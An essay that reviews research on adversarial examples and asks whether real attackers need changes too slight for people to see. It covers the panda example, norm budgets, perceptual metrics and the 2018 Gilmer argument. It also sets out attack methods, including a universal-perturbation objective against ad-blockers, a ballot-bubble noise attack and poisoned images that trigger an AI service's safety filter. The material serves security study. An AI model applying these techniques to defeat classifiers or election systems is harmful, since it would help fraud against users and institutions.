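# When attackers on machine learning need people not to notice: the real-world cases for imperceptible perturbations

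## What it means for an attacker to need to go unnoticed

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. It might be an email given to a spam filter, a photograph given to a face-recognition system, or a sound recording given to a voice assistant. Researchers call whoever designs the input the attacker. The term doesn't imply blame, since it covers both spammers and people who alter their own photographs so that a face-recognition system cannot learn from them.

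Much of the research on this subject concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture, and assumes that the attacker may make only changes too slight for people to see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reported in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that they could find no compelling case in which attackers outside the laboratory need to be so careful. Judging that claim requires separating the several meanings of "imperceptible" in this literature, because an attacker may have reason to care about only one of them.

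### The panda and the norm budget

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, a person sees no difference between them.

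Anyone who has the model can easily compute the pattern. For each value in the image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then moves it in that direction by the same small amount, ε. The added pattern is ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the cost function that measures the model's error. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such small changes work because there are so many of them. If a linear model's n inputs have weights of average size m, the pattern shifts the output by εmn, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

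The change is a perturbation, usually written δ, and the unaltered picture is its starting point. Researchers limit the perturbation with a budget:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The choice of p determines how the size of a change is measured. With p = 2 the formula gives Euclidean distance. With p = ∞ it caps the change to any single value, as with the panda, and by convention p = 0 counts how many values differ. In the usual experiment the attacker is given a random picture and searches for the change that hurts the model most within the budget ε, which serves as a proxy for what a person would fail to notice. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely used attack toolkit, points out that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect.

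### Why a norm is a poor proxy for sight

Gilmer and colleagues show that a change can be subtle to people and large in any norm, using the example of a photograph shifted one pixel to the left. Hardly anyone will notice the shift, yet nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value, and the values change a lot wherever the picture has an edge. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect in two tiny pictures, a dog and a horse, that look much the same after a slight shift or rotation. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had moved by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, also observe that one can uniformly lighten or darken a whole image quite a bit before anybody notices, whereas independent changes to each pixel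 have to be much smaller.

The budget also fails in the other direction by allowing obvious changes. In an online study, Sharif and colleagues asked 201 participants to identify handwritten digits. People read the originals correctly 95% of the time and did just as well (97%) on digits that an attack algorithm had altered in about 4.9% of their pixels. Then a member of the team edited the same digits by hand to mislead people as well as the model. By pixel count, these edits were slightly smaller, at about 4.5%, but they turned the digits into other digits, and accuracy fell to 3%.

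That study asked people what they saw, which is a cruder test than asking whether anything looked different. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran the finer test in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation step by step, stopping when the picture became just noticeably different from the original. The analysis kept the 42 people, out of 68, who passed its attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, people typically stopped at step 62 when the perturbation altered 288 red values scattered at random, but at step 37 when it altered 288 red values around the eyes. At any given step, the two perturbations have the same size under every p-norm, because a p-norm doesn't depend on where in the picture the changes fall, so no choice of p can explain the gap. The finding matters because 27 of the 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed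 used these norms for their attacks.

Researchers have tried to replace norms with perceptual distances, measures meant to track how different two images look to people. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested fifteen candidates against human ratings. Two matter most for the cases that follow:

- DSSIM starts from the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in matching patches of two images and gives 1 when they are identical. DSSIM turns that score into a distance, commonly (1 − SSIM)/2, so that 0 means no difference.
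- LPIPS runs both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. Images that set off similar responses count as similar.

SSIM and LPIPS both improve on raw norms in some respects, but neither settles the question. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM gives the slightly transformed horse only 0.36, but gives 0.95 to a pair of portraits in which one actor's face has been swapped for another's. LPIPS does better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared it with human judgements of seven kinds of perturbation and found that it correlated well with all of them. Sen and colleagues, however, rejected both structural similarity and a distance based on a neural network as accounts of when people first notice a change. These results are compatible, because a measure can rank changes roughly as people do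 and still misjudge the point at which a particular picture starts to look wrong. A tool's limit on perceptual distance is therefore evidence about what people will see, but only a test with people can confirm it.

### Five sets of rules for the attacker

Even a perfect measure of visible difference would help only if visible difference from an original were what the attacker had to avoid. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, which they call the action space, and distinguish five kinds:

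- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker has to use a given starting point, and no person may be able to tell the result from it. The panda is an example.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The starting point is again given, but the attacker may change it as visibly as they like while its content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past a copyright filter.
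- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for real. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards accept as an ordinary face.
- *Content-constrained input.* Anything will do if it carries the required content, and it may look as odd as it likes. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input.* Anything at all will do. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold up whatever the face lock accepts.

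Only the first two of the five cases start from something imposed by somebody else. A spammer who writes a message from scratch has not perturbed anything, so there is no perturbation to measure. There is also no sharp boundary between the first two, since a change that nobody can detect leaves the content intact, and more invasive changes become easier to see before they begin to damage it. The norm budget fits none of the five exactly. It is closest to the indistinguishable case, but uses a formula instead of a person to judge whether a change is detectable.

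The observers also differ from one rule set to the next, so a limit on what people may see always applies to a particular observer. The boxing fans see the border and do not mind, because they want the attack to succeed, while the guards would stop an attack if they noticed it.

### Undetectable beside the original, or unremarkable without it

"Imperceptible" can mean that a person comparing the changed version with the original cannot find the change, or that a person who has never seen the original notices nothing odd. The second requirement is usually much weaker. A photograph with slightly warmer colours fails the first requirement at once but meets the second, because photographs vary widely in colour.

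A person may see that two images differ and still not know which one was altered. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that change an image's colour or texture quite freely. In its study, workers saw an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds and were asked which was realistic. They picked the altered image 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, where guessing would give 50%. Someone with a reason to be suspicious might look for longer than three seconds, though, and Gilmer and colleagues note that what people detect depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look.

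Most observers outside the laboratory see the altered version without the original. A moderator who opens a reported upload sees only the upload, and a security guard has no photograph of the visitor without the disguise. Sen and colleagues concede that a real inspector may have no access to the original, although participants in their own study could always go back to it. Sharif and colleagues treat being inconspicuous as a separate property from being similar, and say that it needs its own tests. Some observers can make the comparison. An artist who alters her own painting before posting it has the original open on the same screen, and somebody who logs in to the same bank every week remembers the page fairly well. For everyone else, a change doesn't need to be invisible beside the original.

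### Hard constraints, binding constraints and mere advantages

Stealth can matter to an attacker in different degrees. A limit is a hard constraint if breaching it makes the attack worthless. The pirate, for example, has nothing to offer viewers who can no longer make out the boxers. A limit is a binding constraint if loosening it would let the attacker do better. Sometimes stealth is merely an advantage. In many of the examples Gilmer and colleagues considered, a subtler attack would have been easier to deny or would have worked for longer before anyone noticed, but an attacker who could not manage a subtle change could still make an obvious one.

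A strict limit on visibility does not always hinder an attacker. If the model is so fragile that an invisible change fools it every time, the attacker gains nothing from a more visible one. How much the limit matters depends on the defence. Using a fixed limit on the size of the change, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of handwritten digits, but fooled a network of the same kind on only 17.9% after training it on adversarial examples. An attacker therefore had much more to gain from a larger change against the second network.

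Some invented numbers show how an attacker might weigh this up. Suppose that an unseen change evades the model 40% of the time and a visible change evades it 90% of the time. An observer notices the visible change with probability q, and whenever that happens the attack fails. If noticing and evading are independent, the visible change succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − q). It beats the unseen change when

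0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.4, that is, when q < 5/9, or about 0.56.

In this example, hiding the change helps the attacker only if the observer catches more than half of all visible changes. If the observer catches 30%, the visible attack still succeeds 63% of the time. Being noticed always defeats the attack, but a visible change is only sometimes noticed, so invisibility is not a hard constraint. It comes close to being one only as q, the probability that the observer notices a visible change, approaches 1.

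In general, the threshold is 1 − u/v, where u is the success rate of the unseen change against the model and v is that of the visible one. If a better defence against tiny changes cuts u from 40% to 10%, the threshold rises to about 0.89, and the defence has mostly given the attacker a reason to stop hiding. The observer's response also matters. If the observer notices every visible change but acts on only half of them, the visible attack succeeds 45% of the time, which is still better than 40% for the unseen one. Penalties make visible changes less attractive. A website might ban an uploader at the first attempt, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest. If being caught harms the attacker as much as one success benefits them, the visible change is better only while q stays below about 0.26.

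### Three questions for each case

Real cases seldom come with such numbers, but the same quantities decide them, and one can ask about each in turn.

1. Is there an observer who could notice? If a filter makes its decision and no person ever looks at the input, q is zero and the attacker has no reason to hide anything. Where there is an observer, it matters whether they have the original to compare, how long they look and what they are looking for.

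2. Would noticing defeat the goal? An ally will tolerate the change and a bystander may shrug at it. Others may act too late, after the attacker already has what they wanted. The owner of a picture may object to a visible change simply because it spoils the picture, even if nobody would ever suspect an attack.

3. Does a visible or simpler route serve as well? The attacker might make a cruder change, choose a different starting point or leave the model alone altogether. Invisibility is a real need only where those alternatives do clearly worse once the attacker has counted the risk of being noticed.

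## The 2018 argument that no such case had been found

Gilmer and colleagues were criticising a line of research that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to start, and his panda had become the field's standard picture. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. The team surveyed well over fifty recent papers on defences against small perturbations. These papers often invoked security but almost never discussed at length a system that somebody might want to fool. So the team looked for a real product, service or system worth attacking, in which the attacker would have to start from a given input and change it undetectably.

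### The claim and the step behind it

Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They did not estimate how rare such cases are, and they allowed twice that a realistic one may yet emerge. They also argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should be able to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who has to obey them. One good case would therefore answer the claim as worded, but it would not justify fifty papers. If a case did turn up, they wanted researchers to test defences on it and to keep studying other kinds of attacker as well.

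They grant that stealth gives an attacker more time and helps with deniability. But they argue that an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change work can try a more visible one or start from a different input. A defender who prepares only for undetectable changes is therefore still exposed to attackers who use these other options.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the strongest defence then available for handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under its own rules, which let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3. They ignored that limit and altered only the background more than two pixels from the pen stroke. Anyone could still read the digits, but the defence failed on all of them. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and typically produced an error within about six tries. The team knew that digits are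 a toy problem, but the result shows that protection against small changes may carry over poorly to large ones.

### Four stock examples

Gilmer and colleagues took the scenarios that other researchers had used as motivation and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would bother with a perturbation at all.

The most common scenario was a stop sign altered so slightly that people still read it correctly but a self-driving car does not. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down defeats the model every time, in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The wind can also knock signs down, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Even the best-known demonstration, by Ivan Evtimov and others, used stickers that were easy to notice. The vandal therefore has an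 alternative to hiding the attack, but hiding it may still be useful, because passing drivers may report a fallen sign within the hour, while a sign that looks normal could go on causing accidents for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety would sometimes strengthen the attack, but they don't try to measure by how much.

The licence plate comes closer to a real case. Two other researchers had suggested that a driver could avoid tickets with a plate that traffic cameras misread. The authorities issue the plate, so the driver cannot choose the starting point, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that the driver might want it to look unchanged in case the police stop the car for some other reason. They object that people can review the camera's photographs, and that anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can contest it in court. A reviewer will read the true number, because the change is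 invisible to people. The driver would do better to defeat the reviewer as well, with a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud. Even to get past the police, the plate only has to look ordinary, because an officer at the roadside has no clean copy to compare it with.

The altered bank check fails for a similar reason. The fraudster writes a check for a small amount and perturbs it so that the bank's model reads a larger one. Once a teller compares the image with the transaction and sees the mismatch, the bank reverses the payment. A traditional forgery, in which the written amount matches the amount paid out, may go unnoticed for longer. Whether it pays better depends on how quickly the fraudster can withdraw the money and how soon a teller looks, neither of which the paper discusses. The plate and the check both show a weakness of undetectable changes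 that is unrelated to norms. The changes mislead the machine but leave the record correct for anyone who reads it later, so they help the attacker only if nobody reviews the record or the review comes too late.

The last example is a face-recognition system at a checkpoint that admits only people on a list. In 2016 Sharif and others showed that specially made spectacle frames could make such a system mistake the wearer for somebody else. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if a guard is present, an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which might fool the guard too. The guard may have instructions to compare each visitor with the photograph the system has matched, and an intruder relying on the glasses would fail that check. If the guard doesn't make the comparison, the intruder only has to look like a normal visitor. Either way, the intruder has to avoid notice, but it doesn't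 matter how closely the disguised face resembles the intruder's own.

### Two conditions at once

The face example shows that the category looks empty partly because of how it is defined. The definition requires both an imposed starting point and an undetectable change. The intruder can wear any convincing face, and the person pirating the boxing match can make visible changes, so neither qualifies. An attacker can therefore have urgent reasons to go unnoticed and still fall outside the category.

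Gilmer and colleagues had a good reason to define such a case so narrowly, because the papers they were criticising made both assumptions. Their argument is strong against treating those papers' experiments as a model of real attacks. It gives much less support to the broader idea that attackers can ignore human observers, which their paper doesn't claim.

Complete undetectability is also a demanding standard. Taken literally, it excludes an attacker who needs to get past 99 observers in 100, although in practice that attacker is in almost the same position as one who needs to get past all of them. The paper allows for a *probability* that people can tell the two versions apart, and it notes that some attacks benefit from a low probability without needing it to be zero. Its main claim, however, is about attackers who require indistinguishability, and it leaves out the intermediate cases.

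### When a soft constraint still binds

Those intermediate cases matter because a constraint that isn't hard can still shape an attack. The invented attacker from earlier evades the model 40% of the time with an unseen change and 90% with a visible one. If observers notice and stop 80% of visible changes, the visible route succeeds only 18% of the time, so the attacker will prefer the unseen change. Gilmer and colleagues are right that a defence that blocked every unseen change would not stop this attacker, but it would cut the success rate from 40% to 18%. The constraint binds because the attacker could succeed 90% of the time without observers.

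Much therefore depends on how often someone is looking. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, considers the objection that someone would notice and report a visibly altered road sign. He answers that people cannot police every input to a system that runs at scale, and that an attacker can wait until no one is watching. If a system verifies millions of faces, having a person check each one would defeat the purpose of automating it. This argument is convincing when the operator would have to employ people to look, but less convincing when someone will see the input anyway, such as the guard at the door or the customer who receives the message.

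People who do look may notice more than attack designers expect. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings to assess "unrestricted" attacks, which drop the norm budget but still aim for natural-looking pictures. People could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, although earlier papers had called these attacks imperceptible. Raters are probably more alert than someone scrolling through a feed, so the finding likely overstates how often ordinary observers would notice. Still, it weakens the assumption that attackers can always replace tiny changes with larger ones that look just as innocent.

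Protecting a model against small changes often makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs, so how much accuracy a defender should give up depends on how many attackers actually hide. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the lost accuracy helps with the simplest attack, which is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. They reproduce a comparison in which one defended model outperformed an undefended one only if attackers using the specified small changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

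Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple formula for the trade-off. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that every error costs the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, a robust model is worth having only if the accuracy it gives up, z, satisfies

z < A × p.

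With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. But if the defence works only against small changes, p should count only the attackers who make them. If that is one attacker in ten, the acceptable loss drops to about 0.1 points. It rises again where a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues expect in some loan fraud.

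They also say the 2018 argument might weaken over time because it relies on attackers having easier options, which defenders can remove. They think that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security but neglects its models, attacking a model will eventually become the easiest way in. Similarly, if defenders learn to catch visible changes reliably, the remaining attackers could have more reason to hide their changes.

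### A cursory search, and some longer ones

Gilmer and colleagues called their example scenarios sketches and "only a first, cursory step", and said that they did not fully understand the systems involved. They were describing the scenarios they found convincing, but the caution applies more strongly to the one they could not find. A rough sketch can be enough to show that a threat is plausible, but it cannot rule out others. The best evidence for their claim is indirect. The researchers who wrote the defence papers had every reason to produce a good example, and they kept offering stop signs and checks. But those researchers did not run the systems in question and may not have known what attackers were doing to them.

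Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) soon agreed with Gilmer and colleagues' reasoning in *Adversarial Examples*, but added no search of their own. They repeated the point that removing a stop sign is easier than perturbing it. They added that in most cases no person supervises the model's inputs, so they saw little reason to insist on changes that a person would miss. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they accepted that an attacker may benefit from stealth. They thought small changes mattered mainly outside security, for example when a worn sensor slightly distorts a model's input.

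Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had better evidence. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried to break them. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. They judged unsophisticated attacks to be more likely than carefully computed perturbations and just as hard to stop. Their lead author had also worked on the stop-sign stickers, so he was criticising a field he had contributed to. In summarising the 2018 paper, however, they report its failure to find a case as a finding that "no realistic scenario requires imperceptible adversarial examples". Their experience supports only the original wording, because it comes from one organisation's systems.

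Raff and colleagues searched more widely, examining eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. For each case they asked, among other things, whether the attacker had an easier option and whether the attack would achieve its purpose. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks and obtained $77 million. Another attack got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by inserting text that it associated with safe programs. As Raff and colleagues describe them, none of the eight attacks depended on making an undetectable change to a given input.

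In one of the eight, an observer could get in the attacker's way. Researchers had designed a printed patch, worn on a hat, that stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues object that a conspicuous patch lets everyone see that the wearer is trying to hide, and may attract the scrutiny the wearer wanted to avoid. A hat that looked like any other would solve this problem, however, so the attacker only needs to look ordinary, which does not meet the 2018 definition. Raff and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker could change a diagnosis by undetectably altering a medical scan, but could achieve the same thing with much less effort by altering the patient's record.

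The review by Raff and colleagues is the most useful check on the 2018 claim, but like any catalogue, it includes only attacks that somebody noticed or that researchers announced. A criminal who relied on going unnoticed, and succeeded, would not appear in it. They also left out cases without independent documentation, which is sensible but means the review misses more attacks.

Surveying people in industry has not filled the gap either. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that all six of the most studied kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, are relevant in practice, although researchers tend to assume attackers have too much access to data and models. This counts against dismissing the attacks as fiction, but the questionnaire was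 mainly about who can access a company's data and models, and it did not test whether an attacker with that access has to hide. *Ares* (2022), by contrast, reports that practitioners remained unmoved by the usual assumptions about attackers, but their attitude is not evidence about what attackers need.

### The assumption in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using the assumption, sometimes while citing the paper that questioned it. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified defences, which guarantee that no change within a certain distance can alter a model's answer, may give users a false sense of security. Yet they also call the size of the guaranteed region a "reliable proxy" for how detectable an attack would be, and cite Gilmer and colleagues for it, although the 2018 paper calls such distance measures a poor proxy for what people see. They also list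 check fraud as an attack without mentioning the 2018 paper's objection to that example. For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) still gives keeping malicious changes undetected as a reason for limiting their size, along with consistent evaluation.

Others have stopped claiming that the small-change problem describes real attackers. Another position paper, *Position* (2025), on adversarial research with language models, calls robustness against small perturbations a "toy" problem and complains that progress has been slow even there. Small perturbations can also be worth studying as basic science, for what they reveal about how models learn, which is a separate question from whether an attacker needs them. Goodfellow noted this scientific value in the 2018 paper itself, and both *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*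 (2019) and Raff and colleagues have argued for it since.

Two scenarios from 2026 include an explicit reason for hiding the perturbations. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who adds perturbations to harmless pictures and spreads them online. When people later include these pictures in requests to an AI service, its safety filter wrongly blocks them. The paper says the perturbations have to be imperceptible so that people keep sharing the pictures without noticing the tampering. This is a sensible reason to avoid ugly noise, but the attacker chooses which pictures to spread, and the people who share them may never have seen the originals. A picture that looks normal and appealing would therefore do, even if it differed a good deal from the original.

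The stronger possible case concerns elections. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) suppose that officials use a machine-learning model to decide which bubbles on a paper ballot voters have filled in. An attacker breaks into a ballot printer's systems and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside candidate A, so that the model reads it as filled. If a voter leaves the race blank, the ballot is counted as a vote for A. If a voter chooses B, the ballot appears to have two votes, and the researchers assume that officials discard it. Votes for A are unaffected, because those voters fill in the bubble over the noise.

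Suppose that B has a share p_b of the vote and leads by Δ. If the noise always works, the share of ballots that the attacker has to alter to bring the two candidates level on average is

Δ / (1 + Δ − p_b).

If B has 50%, A has 48% and 2% of voters leave the race blank, that comes to 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. In a race with 100,000 ballots, some 3,850 voters would be holding an altered one. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting the noise and reporting it, there would be a 98% chance of at least one report. Voters can also compare the noise with the clean bubble for B on the same sheet. The attacker cannot choose a different ballot design, and visible noise would probably expose the whole operation, so both of the 2018 conditions are nearly met.

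Kamal and colleagues trained the four models themselves and targeted none that American elections use. They did print and scan 144,000 altered images, which makes the physical side of the attack more credible. But somebody who controls a ballot printer may have simpler ways to interfere with an election. The attack also has the same weakness as the perturbed check, since people would still see the blank bubbles as blank and a hand count of the same ballots would undo the fraud.

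## The reply from ad-blocking: users must not see the change

Later in 2018, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues answered Gilmer and colleagues in *AdVersarial* with the example of ad-blockers, programs that hide advertisements on web pages. They called ad-blocking by visual content "a perfect example" of a case that fits the usual assumptions. An ad-blocker runs on the user's computer, so its opponents can download it and study its classifier. These opponents have to get particular ads past it, because an advertising network can't keep drawing new ads until one slips through. They also don't want the user to notice the attack.

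Knowing the classifier makes an attack easier to compute but doesn't affect whether the attacker has to hide it. The reply to the claim that no such case had been found therefore depends on the attacker having to start from specific ads and keep the user from noticing the change. These match the two conditions in the 2018 definition, an imposed starting point and an undetectable change.

### From filter lists to pictures

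Most ad-blockers rely on filter lists, maintained by volunteers, that identify ads by their web addresses and the page's code. Website publishers respond by changing the code. Facebook, for example, keeps rewriting the code behind the word "Sponsored" so that blockers cannot find it, although the word looks the same on screen.

A perceptual ad-blocker is supposed to end this contest by looking for what a person would see. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission require ads to be recognisable, so publishers cannot simply remove the signs that give an ad away. Existing designs differ in how much of the page they pass to the classifier:

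- Ad-Highlighter, a research extension from 2017, checks individual images for the AdChoices logo, which many ad networks place on their ads.
- Percival, a blocker built into the Chromium browser, classifies each image as the browser draws it.
- Sentinel, a project of the company behind Adblock Plus, gives a screenshot to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each thing it finds. The blocker can then cover whatever is in the box.

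Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven classifiers that together cover all three designs. Sentinel's network was not public, so they trained a substitute with the same architecture on 2,901 screenshots, and the team members who attacked it were not the ones who built it. Most tests used images, ad frames and screenshots from ten large news sites. The table gives the change they allowed in each attack and how often the attack hid the ad from the classifier. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 2/255 equals two steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

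| Classifier | What it looks for | Change allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | AdChoices logo | up to 3 transparent rows or columns | 100% |
| SIFT, which matches edges and corners | AdChoices logo with text | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition | the word "AdChoices" | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 2.0 | 100% |
| Object detector on ad frames | AdChoices logo | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 | 100% |
| Neural network on ad frames | the ad itself | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2/255 | 100% |
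| Percival | large ads | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2/255 | 100% |
| Object detector on whole pages | all visible ads | publisher: mask over the page, 99% transparent | 100% |
| | | publisher: strip below ads on BBC pages, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 3/255 | 100% |
| | | ad network: one pattern for all its ads on BBC pages, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 | 95% |

The paper's text gives 100% instead of 95% for the last attack. The difference hardly matters because the test sets were small, with 20 screenshots for each whole-page attack.

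### One pattern for many pages

The attack on average hashing needs no optimisation. Average hashing shrinks an image to a fixed size and records which pixels are brighter than average. The ad blocker then compares the resulting code with those of known logos. Faint noise barely affects the code, but adding a few transparent rows at the edge of a logo shifts the rest of the shrunken image and changes the code. Because the added rows are transparent, the logo looks the same when placed over the ad.

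Whole pages were harder to attack because the publisher controls only the page around the ad frames, an ad network controls only what appears inside them, and neither knows exactly what the other will supply. Computing a new perturbation for every combination of page and ad would be impractical, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for one perturbation δ that would work on many pages.

Their object detector considers 10,647 possible boxes on each page and keeps those in which its confidence exceeds a threshold τ of 0.5. To hide every ad, the attacker collects example pages x and minimises

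Σₓ Σ_b max(conf_b(x ⊙ δ) − (τ − κ), 0),

where conf_b is the detector's confidence in box b, x ⊙ δ is the page with the perturbation applied, and κ is a small safety margin. A box adds to the total only while its confidence is above τ − κ. When the total reaches zero, the detector finds no ads on any of the example pages.

The team used 200 example screenshots to compute a 20-kilobyte pattern that a publisher can repeat across the whole page as an almost transparent layer. Visitors can still click on everything underneath. The pattern hid all the ads from the detector on 20 screenshots from sites that the team had not used to compute it. The ad network's task was more difficult because the detector relied more on the layout around an ad than on the ad itself. No single pattern worked for all ads on all sites, so the team computed one for the BBC's pages alone.

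Tramèr and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible, but they report no test with people. They treat a small norm as sufficient, although a limit of ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 2.0 would let an attacker switch four colour values from zero to the maximum. The transparent rows and the 99% transparent layer are more convincing, because how they work explains why a visitor would see little or nothing.

These two attacks also fall outside the usual norm budget on the picture itself. Tramèr and colleagues point out that training a model on adversarial examples generally protects it only against the kind of change the defender chose, so they agree with Gilmer and colleagues about the limits of such defences.

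### What a user would notice

A successful attack puts an ad in front of someone who has installed an ad blocker. That person can see that the blocker has failed, whether or not the ad contains hidden noise, and can report the ad to the blocker's maintainers. An invisible perturbation therefore conceals only how the ad got through. The attacker has to keep the user from noticing damage to the ad or the page.

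Such damage costs money, and not only with people who block ads. Tramèr and colleagues assume that a site does not know in advance who is running a blocker, so it has to show the altered ad to everyone. Suppose that a fraction b of visitors use a blocker, that a visible alteration always evades it but destroys a fraction d of the ad's value, and that an unseen alteration costs nothing but works only a fraction u of the time. For every visitor, the visible version earns 1 − d of the full value and the unseen version earns 1 − b(1 − u). The visible version is better when

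d < b(1 − u).

Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that 22% of web users had ad-blockers. If an unseen change always gets past the blocker, as it nearly does in their experiments, the advertiser has no reason to accept any visible damage to the ad. If a better blocker stopped half of the unseen changes, a visible change would be the better choice as long as it reduced the ad's value by less than 11%. If the blocker stopped all of them, that threshold would rise to 22%. So the advertiser prefers an invisible change but does not require one. At present, the advertiser loses almost nothing by keeping the change invisible.

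Publishers' behaviour also suggests that they will tolerate users noticing their countermeasures. According to a count that Tramèr and colleagues cite, about 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites try to detect or evade ad-blockers. A site that detects one may openly ask the visitor to switch it off or refuse to show the page. Facebook has gone further and planted fake ad labels in ordinary posts, so that blockers hide posts that their users wanted to read. A company willing to do this seems very unlikely to abandon an attack because it causes faint speckling. A site that can identify blocker users could also show the altered ads only to them, in which case even a badly damaged ad would earn more than a blocked one.

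A common way for a site to detect an ad blocker is to plant a honeypot, harmless content that the blocker mistakes for an ad, and check whether it disappears. Tramèr and colleagues made a page footer that triggered their whole-page detector on 19 of 20 pages. A honeypot should blend into the page so that it does not annoy other visitors, but the publisher designs it from scratch, so visitors have no original to compare it with. That makes it a non-suspicious input in the 2018 scheme. Visitors who use a blocker may find out about the honeypot anyway when the site asks them to turn the blocker off.

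The advertiser is a more demanding observer. It can compare the altered ad with the picture it supplied, and it may not want its brand to appear in a grainy or discoloured ad. But it also wants people to see the ad, so it might accept a small loss of quality to reach them. Tramèr and colleagues did not ask any advertisers how much distortion they would tolerate, and the argument for strict invisibility depends heavily on the answer.

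The law requires only that ads be recognisable. An ad network can't erase the disclosure or make it illegible, but it can redesign the logo if it stays readable. Many versions of the AdChoices logo are already in use despite the industry's design guidelines, and a list of 12 exact copies missed 33 of the 41 logos on the ten news sites. Tramèr and colleagues also cite research showing that fewer than 27% of users understand what the logo means. Few people are likely to object to a slightly odd version of a symbol they don't understand. The law therefore requires only that the change preserve the content, though an undetectable change would be less open to dispute.

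### Who is stuck with a particular ad

Whether an attacker must start from a particular image depends on who the attacker is. An ad network has to deliver the pictures its customers send, but an advertiser can commission several designs, run them all through a downloaded copy of the classifier and publish one that passes. Percival missed 3 of 33 large ads even without an attack. If it missed each new design independently at that rate, an advertiser who tried ten would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one that passed. In practice the classifier may miss the same kinds of ad repeatedly, which would slow the search or show the advertiser what to imitate. Either way, the advertiser needs no perturbation. The ad network cannot choose among designs like this, and Tramèr and colleagues use the ad network as their example when they argue that attackers face specific inputs.

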